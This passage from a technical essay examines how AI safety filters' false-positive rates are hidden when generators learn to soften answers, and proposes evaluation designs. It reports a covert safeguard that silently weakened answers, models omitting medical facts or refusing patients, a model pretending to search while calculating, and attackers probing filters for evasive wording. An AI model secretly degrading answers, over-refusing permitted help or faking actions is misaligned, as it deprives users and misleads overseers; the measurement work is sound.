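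The model also changed, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Interventions would fall even with the old filter if, for example, the new model ran fewer commands that look like an attack while programming. Anthropic did update the classifiers, so there is no reason to credit the model with most of the improvement, but the published percentage combines the effects of a new filter, a new policy and a new model.

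The system card for Fable 5.1 adds that its cybersecurity filter has a wider safety margin than before and still triggers more readily than the one on Claude Opus 5. None of these announcements gives the number of harmless requests tested, so readers can't calculate an FPR from the percentages.

As the filters become narrower, the way the model writes its answers may matter more. A filter that blocks all of virology can work from the topic alone, but one that permits a textbook explanation and blocks a laboratory protocol depends on how detailed the answer is. A model can learn to leave out the detail that would be blocked. A further fall in flags would then be harder to interpret than the fall in August, which came from a deliberate change to the rules.

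### Visible blocks and complaints

Users quickly noticed the launch filters. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic expected this. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that some legitimate scientific and security work could be passed to the weaker model.

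Benchmark testers produced more systematic evidence. Several independent organisations told DeepLearning.AI that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Benchmarks are useful for spotting wrongful blocks because every model gets the same tasks, and most of the tasks have no harmful purpose. They are less useful for estimating how often ordinary users are blocked, since few people regularly do tasks like those in ProgramBench.

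Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that weakened answers without notifying users. It did this when it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics learned of the safeguard from a paragraph in the 319-page system card. The backlash began within hours of the release.

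The critics Goldman quotes object to the policy, but none of them describes noticing a weakened answer. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in an underhand way, and Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, joked about a model that becomes a bit dumb whenever a medical project involves AI. They had had the model for only a few hours, so the episode doesn't prove that users would never have found out. But in this case people learned about the softened answers from a document before any complaints about quality exposed them.

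Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard so that it openly hands such requests to an Opus model. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Some of these false positives might have occurred under the hidden version too, but the affected users would have received no notice to complain about.

This was a deliberate safeguard that a classifier switched on, not learned self-censorship. Both, however, give the user an answer that looks normal but is missing something.

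### Why complaints miss softened answers

Any user who gets a block notice can complain about it, but noticing what a vague answer leaves out requires knowing the subject. Complaints about softened answers will therefore come mostly from experts, although they need those answers least.

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 200 users and one in ten complains, for a total of 20 complaints. Training then teaches the generator to soften its answers, so the filter blocks only 50 of these users and the other 150 get vague answers. If one in ten blocked users complains but only one in 200 users with vague answers does, the company receives about 6 complaints. Complaints have fallen by about 70%, although none of the 200 users gets a full answer. The complaint rates are invented, but the count will fall whenever people complain less about vague answers than about blocks.

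Appeals also don't cover softened answers. An appeal reviewer looks up the blocked item and decides whether the filter was right. When the model softens its answer, the filter blocks nothing, so the reviewer has no decision to overturn.

Keeping more data doesn't solve this either. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for models in Fable 5's class, partly to help it identify false positives, though it has since made exceptions for some business customers. Reviewers can use stored conversations to find harmless requests that the filter blocked, but if the model censored its own answer, the full version was never written and so can't be reviewed.

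Users sometimes notice a decline that nobody has announced. According to Goldman, many developers complained earlier in 2026 after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code in ways they said made it worse. Programmers are unusually likely to notice such changes because they use the tool every day and can see whether the code runs. Someone who asks a single question about a medicine has no earlier answer for comparison and no quick way to test the one they get.

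## Evaluation designs that separate the generator from the filter

Logs, complaints and appeals don't include the answers that a generator has stopped writing. An evaluator therefore has to get those answers elsewhere, most simply from a generator that still writes them, and run the filter on them.

### Two generators, one set of requests

In a crossed test, the reference generator and the deployed generator answer the same harmless requests, and the filter scores every answer without blocking any. Annotators judge which answers are harmless, without knowing who wrote them or what the filter decided. Let h be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let f be 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. Summing over all requests, with R for the reference generator and D for the deployed one,

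reference FPR = Σ h(R) × f(R) / Σ h(R)

observed FPR = Σ h(D) × f(D) / Σ h(D).

Suppose an evaluator collects 2,040 requests. The reference generator answers 40 of them harmfully, so the evaluator drops those 40 for both generators. Both generators give harmless answers to the other 2,000.

| | Deployed answer flagged | Deployed answer passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer flagged | 8 | 92 | 100 |
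| Reference answer passed | 4 | 1,896 | 1,900 |
| Total | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |

The reference FPR is 100 in 2,000, or 5%, and the observed FPR is 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%. With n requests,

suppressed harmless answers = n × (reference FPR − observed FPR),

which comes to 88. It might seem that the number should be 92, since the filter flagged only the reference answer on 92 requests. But a generator writes a slightly different answer each time, and some answers land just above the threshold by luck. Two runs of a single generator would also disagree on some requests, about equally often in each direction. The 4 requests on which the filter flagged only the deployed answer give a rough measure of this luck, and subtracting them leaves 88. Sampling error puts the gap between the two rates, 4.4 percentage points, somewhere between 3.5 and 5.3.

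Labelling usually costs more than computing, so annotators can label all 112 answers that the filter flagged here and only a random sample of those it passed. They label the two sets mixed together, and use the sample to confirm that nearly all the passed answers are harmless.

The test assumes that the two generators differ only in caution. If the reference generator also writes longer or more dramatic answers, the filter may react to that instead. Requests about cooking or spreadsheets can test for this, because caution shouldn't affect the answers. If the filter still flags the reference generator's answers more often on these requests, some of the gap comes from style.

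The evaluator can score the same 4,000 answers with a competing filter for almost no extra work. This removes the advantage the old filter has on live traffic.

### Frozen answers and sample sizes

A developer who updates a filter every week may not want to run a crossed test each time. They can instead keep one set of full, harmless answers, written by experts or a helpful-only model, and rescore it whenever the filter or its threshold changes. Any change in the FPR then comes from the filter, as with the fixed sets of requests described earlier. The set takes a lot of work to write and label, but little to rescore.

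The set of harmless answers has to be large if the filter rarely makes mistakes. If the filter flags none of n answers, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the rate p at which this would happen 5% of the time. That gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. With no flags in 3,000 answers, the bound is about 0.1%. One flag raises it to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. With no flags in only 300 answers, the true rate could still be 1%.

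The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 50 of the 3,000 answers concern toxicology, finding no false positives among those 50 is compatible with an FPR of almost 6% on that subject. The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Thirty paraphrases of each of 100 answers make 3,000 texts, but they contain little more information than the original 100.

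An evaluator needs roughly 1,800 answers to measure a false-positive rate of about 5% to within 1 percentage point, and roughly 19,000 to measure a rate of about 0.5% to within 0.1 points.

The content of the set matters as much as its size. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that the false positives of its guard model, which reads answers, were concentrated in three of six public test sets. WildGuard flagged about 1% of XSTest's harmless requests in the tests described earlier, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard was 77% accurate on another collection of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill a mosquito. It therefore wrongly flagged about 23% of them.

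A test writer can avoid gaps by working through the filter's own policy. For each of the 2,940 subcategories in its policy, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the purpose. Those pairs train an input filter, but a test writer could pair answers in the same way, for example by matching each forbidden laboratory protocol with a textbook explanation of the same chemistry.

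A frozen set stops being a fair test once developers tune the filter on it. They should hold back part of it and test the filter on that part only before a release. The set also goes out of date as users start asking about new subjects. And it gives no information about the deployed generator, so measuring how many false positives are hidden by self-censorship still requires that generator's answers to the same requests.

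### Replaying live requests

Hand-picked requests may look nothing like real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI avoids this problem when it forecasts how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. To study a filter, an evaluator could have a reference generator write the reply instead, then run the filter on that reply without showing it to anyone. This would estimate the reference FPR on the product's own traffic.

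The evaluator should also replay the deployed generator, because a replay never reproduces the live product exactly. The largest error in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 concerned a habit of using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the test environment, rather than to changes in what users asked, by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Suppose a filter's FPR is 0.30% in the live log, 0.45% on the deployed generator's replayed answers and 2.0% on the reference generator's. The evaluator should compare the 0.45% with the 2.0%, because both include the replay's distortions.

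A replayed conversation also contains the deployed generator's earlier replies. If those replies are cautious, the reference generator may continue cautiously too, which would make the estimate too low. Repeating the analysis on opening messages alone would show how much this lowers the estimate.

Privacy limits what an evaluator can replay. OpenAI's researchers removed identifying details automatically and used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Excluding business accounts could matter a lot when evaluating a filter, because many professional chemists and security researchers probably use them. Human annotators also have to read some of the answers, although they can concentrate on the flagged ones.

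Uniform sampling wastes effort when errors cluster in a few subjects. If 1% of traffic concerns sensitive science, a sample of 10,000 requests contains only about 100 such requests. An evaluator could instead replay 5,000 sensitive requests and 5,000 others. If the filter wrongly flags 500 of the sensitive requests (10%) and 5 of the others (0.1%), the overall false positive rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. Replaying requests still can't cover subjects that users have stopped asking about.

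### Reweighting the log

Reweighting counts a logged answer more heavily if the reference generator was more likely to write it than the generator that produced it. This requires no new answers, but it works only where the two generators' answers overlap.

Even with overlap, a few large weights can ruin the estimate. Suppose a log contains 10,000 harmless answers, of which 9,997 have a weight of 0.7 and three have a weight of 1,000. The filter passed all 9,997. The estimated reference FPR is then about 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on how many of the other three it flagged. The effective sample size,

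(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

measures how many equally weighted answers would be as informative. Here it is about 33.

Medical researchers have this problem when they use old records to evaluate a treatment policy that doctors didn't follow. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, and the largest weight was about 10¹⁵. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), 500 patients had an effective sample size of one for evaluating a policy of random treatment.

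Language models are especially prone to the problem because an answer's weight is the product of a ratio for every token. If the reference generator gives each token of a 500-token answer 2% more probability, the answer's weight is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with the length of the text. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, in a fairly general setting, the sample needs roughly exp(K) items, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reference distribution from the deployed one. A divergence of 10 requires about 22,000 answers, and 20 requires about 485 million.

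Evaluators often cap the weights, which *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes as accepting some bias to reduce variance. With a cap of 50 in the example, one flag among the three heavy answers would give an estimate of 0.5% instead of 10%. The bias is probably in the wrong direction here, because the cap most discounts the heaviest answers, which are the ones the deployed generator has learned to avoid.

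Warning signs are easy to compute. The stroke study cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the records; in the example it is 0.3%. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026) checks a related kind of estimate by fitting a curve to the largest weights and accepting the result only if the curve's tail is thin enough. A log that fails such checks can't support an estimate of the reference FPR, however many answers it contains.

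Reweighting also requires exact probabilities from both models, which few outsiders can get. If the generator reasons before it answers, many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so the answer's total probability is impractical to compute. The method is best kept for comparing two versions of a generator that differ only slightly.

### Releasing or reviewing flagged items

The payments company Stripe has a version of the missing-label problem. When its fraud model blocks a risky card payment, Stripe can't observe whether the cardholder would have disputed it. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that the simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would block.

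Manapat illustrates this with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold. Stripe releases 5,000 of them, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so the precision is 80%. Each released payment stands for 20, which implies 80,000 cases of fraud above the threshold. Another 10,000 cases scored below it, so the recall is 80,000 in 90,000, or 89%. The same numbers also give an FPR. About 20,000 of the 910,000 honest payments scored above the threshold, or 2.2%. (For the real system, Stripe's *How we built it* reports that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments.)

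A better version releases more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the highest scores. The analyst then weights each released payment by one over its chance of release. This saves money but brings back large weights. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, one payment with a weight of 10,000 could make the numbers jump as it entered or left the window. Manapat also warns against treating repeated attempts as independent, and recommends releasing or blocking a whole payment session. A chatbot operator should likewise randomise by conversation, because blocked users often rephrase and try again.

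A chatbot operator rarely needs to release flagged answers to measure its filter's precision, and doing so would be reckless if some of them might help a user build a weapon. A reviewer can read a flagged answer and judge it directly, whereas fraud comes to light only after a payment goes through. Reviewing 400 randomly chosen flagged answers is enough to estimate precision to within about 5 percentage points.

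However, neither release nor review measures suppression. In Case B of the earlier example, precision was 27% both before and after training, so a reviewer would see no sign that 441 harmless answers had disappeared. Also reviewing the passed answers would give the full observed FPR, but not the reference FPR.

Stripe can release blocked payments because customers attempt them before the fraud model decides. With a suppressed answer, there is nothing to release.

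### Twin generators

A crossed test can show that the deployed generator avoids text that the filter would flag, but not why. To test whether the flag penalty is the cause, a developer can train two generators from the same checkpoint with the same data and settings, but apply the penalty to only one. Both generators then answer the same harmless requests, and the difference in the filter's FPR on their answers is the effect of the penalty. The generator trained without the penalty still has the rest of its safety training, so it is closer to a realistic product than a helpful-only model is.

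One pair of twins isn't enough, because training runs differ by chance. Lee and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could move a model's refusal rate by 40 percentage points. Suppose a developer trains three pairs, and the penalty lowers the FPR by 3.1, 0.4 and 4.0 points. The average is 2.5, but the 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to 7.2, so the penalty might have no effect. Testing each pair on more requests would barely help, since most of the variation is between training runs. With eight pairs and the same average and spread, the interval would be about 0.9 to 4.1.

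Most developers can't train sixteen large models for one experiment. They can instead run the earlier stages of training once and repeat only the last stage for each model, or use small models and accept that the result may not hold for large ones. Twins trained from the same checkpoint share any gaps that filtered training data left in it, so comparing them won't reveal those gaps.

The developer could make the experiment more informative by training a third generator against a filter that makes different mistakes. General caution should affect both penalised generators, but each should avoid its own filter's false positives more than those of the other filter. That pattern would be strong evidence that generators learn a particular filter's errors. None of the training experiments described earlier tested for it directly.

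### A second filter kept out of training

Running a second filter over the generator's answers from before and after training takes much less work. If the deployed filter's false positive rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while the second filter's falls only from 4% to 3.5%, the generator has probably learned to avoid wording that triggers the deployed filter in particular. If both rates drop tenfold, either the answers have become milder in general or the two filters make the same mistakes.

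Shared mistakes are common enough to be a concern. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents, but Gemma-2-9B didn't. An evaluator can measure the overlap on the frozen set before choosing a second filter. If the first filter wrongly flags 5% of the set and the second 4%, independent errors would coincide on about 0.2% of the answers. If they coincide on 2%, half of the second filter's errors are shared, and it will be a poor check on the first.

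An evaluator could also set both filters to the same FPR on the frozen answers at the start and then keep the thresholds fixed, so that later differences come from the generator's text. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guard models by setting each one's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items, separately for requests and responses. At that limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek 46.6%, although their F1 scores on requests were almost identical.

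The second filter is useful only while the developer keeps it out of training entirely. If the developer uses it to clean training data or to choose which version of the generator to release, the generator will start to adapt to it as well. It also doesn't measure how many harmless answers are missing, because it is still applied only to what the deployed generator wrote.

### Looking for missing facts

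None of the designs so far can distinguish a softened answer from a complete one. In the crossed test, 88 harmless answers were replaced, but some of the replacements may have contained the same information in different words. On other requests, the filter may have passed both answers even though the deployed generator left information out. Evaluators need to compare the content of the answers to find out what users lost.

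Before anyone sees an answer, an expert lists the facts that a complete and harmless reply should contain. For the student's question about bleach, the list might include the name of the gas, the reaction that produces it and its effect on the lungs. Graders then mark each fact as present, partly present or missing in both generators' answers, without knowing which generator wrote which answer. Sharma and colleagues scored attacks on Constitutional Classifiers in a similar way, with a grader giving one point for each expected technical detail that an attacker had extracted.

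*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) applied a checklist like this to medical advice. For each of 60 scenarios, a physician listed six to eight critical actions and marked the ones likely to conflict with safety training. Some scenarios had two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one such scenario, a patient with ten days of alprazolam left asked how to taper off it safely. Claude Opus 4.6 wouldn't give the patient a schedule, but it gave one to a psychiatrist who asked about a similar case.

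Across five models and eight audited pairs of scenarios, answers to patients covered 68.9% of the sensitive actions, meaning those that conflict with safety training, and answers to doctors covered 82.0%. For the other actions, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%. Marking the sensitive actions in advance makes the comparison much more informative, because a short or careless answer should miss actions of both kinds, whereas caution should mainly affect the sensitive ones. The answers to doctors also help show when a model lacks the knowledge. Llama 4 covered only 54.8% of the sensitive actions even for doctors, so it may not have known the rest. The evidence has weaknesses, since the patient and doctor versions differed in wording and clinical detail as well as in who was asking, and Opus graded the answers, including its own.

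Omissions are easy for graders to overlook. A second AI judge with a simpler rubric gave a perfect score for omissions to 477 of the 551 answers in which the detailed evaluation had found a harmful omission. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with that judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the rubric rather than the judge. A polite referral can score well when graders are asked whether an answer helps the user overall, but not when they are asked about each fact separately.

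An AI model can do a first pass at finding omissions. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) includes a prompt that has a model search a medical answer for even the smallest harmful omission and rate the omission's seriousness and its own confidence. A prompt like that will produce false alarms, so the evaluator should also run it on answers that experts consider complete and count the omissions it reports.

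An omission hides a filter error only if the filter would have flagged the full answer. The evaluator can test this by adding the missing fact to the deployed generator's answer and running the filter again. Suppose a comparison of 400 pairs finds 60 deployed answers with a missing fact, and the filter flags 25 of them once the fact is restored. The generator's caution has then hidden a false positive on about 6% of the requests, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The other 35 answers are also worse than they should be, but fixing the filter wouldn't improve them.

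This design takes the most work because it requires an expert for each subject and a careful reading of each pair. A few hundred pairs on the subjects where the filter makes most of its mistakes would be a sensible start.

### Objections

The observed FPR is the right number for predicting how many users will encounter a wrongful block, because companies are unlikely to offer a helpful-only model to the public. The reference FPR, which is measured with such a model, is for decisions that shouldn't depend on how cautious the generator currently is, such as choosing between filters or lowering a threshold.

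The choice of reference generator is still partly arbitrary, and using several shows how much the measured FPR depends on it. Suppose the filter's FPR is 5% on answers from a helpful-only model, 4% on experts' answers and 3% on answers from a twin trained without the flag penalty, but 0.6% on the deployed generator's answers. The size of the hidden error is uncertain, but all three comparisons indicate that it exists. If the FPR were high only on the helpful-only model's answers, that model's peculiar style would be a likely explanation.

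Disputes about what counts as harmful are harder to settle. Even with a written rubric, the physicians in the medical study agreed only moderately about omissions. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews the cases in which its filter seemed to have missed harm and attributes most of them to errors in the benchmarks' labels. Like the GLiGuard review described earlier, this review covered only the filter's apparent errors.

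Labeling the answers before scoring them is fairer, as is reporting the FPR under both a strict and a lenient standard. If annotators disagree about 30 of the 100 flagged reference answers in the crossed test, dropping those requests lowers the reference FPR from 5% to 70 in 1,970, or 3.6%. The observed FPR can't be much above 0.6% either way, so the gap remains. If annotators disagreed about 90 of the 100, the gap would disappear.

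Outsiders can run most of these designs on open models, where they can choose both the generator and the filter. Commercial products are much harder to study, because outsiders need a reference generator and the filter's verdicts, and companies seldom provide either. Outsiders also lack private traffic, but public conversations can partly replace it. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three OpenAI models, their estimates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

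An auditor could get the filter's verdicts through a scoring service, which would take a fixed set of expert answers and return only the number flagged in each subject. The auditor would not need access to the filter's weights or to any user's data. The developer would have to limit the number of submissions, because attackers could use detailed verdicts to find wording that gets past the filter.

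### Choosing a design and reporting the result

| Question | Design | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How many harmless answers is the generator's caution keeping from the filter? | Crossed test | Depends on the reference generator |
| Has a filter update changed the FPR? | Frozen answers | The set ages, and developers may tune to it |
| How large is the effect on real traffic? | Replay of live requests | Privacy rules exclude some users |
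| Has a small update to the generator changed the FPR? | Reweighting | A few large weights can decide the result |
| How many current flags are wrong? | Random release or review | Can't detect suppressed answers |
| Did the flag penalty cause the change? | Twin generators | Needs several training runs |
| Has the generator adapted to this filter in particular? | Second filter | The filters may share mistakes |
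| What information did users lose? | Comparison of facts | Needs experts and careful graders |

A developer with a limited budget could start with a crossed test of about 2,000 requests, reuse the same reference answers to test later filter updates, and have experts compare the facts in a few hundred of the pairs.

Any published false-positive rate should come with at least the following information:

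- **The text.** Where the requests came from, which version of which generator wrote the answers, and whether refusals count as harmless answers.
- **The filter.** Its version, its threshold and the data used to set that threshold, separately for requests and answers.
- **The counts.** The number of harmless items and the number flagged, with an interval, and whether an item is a query, a conversation or a session.
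- **The labels.** The standard for harmlessness, who applied it, how often they disagreed, and whether blocks inside a deliberate safety margin count as errors.
- **The training.** Whether this filter, or a related one, supplied rewards for the generator or removed any of its training data.
- **Refusals.** Separate totals for the filter and the model, which Zhang and colleagues obtained from stored responses.
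- **A second rate.** The same filter's FPR, at the same threshold, on harmless answers that the deployed generator didn't write.
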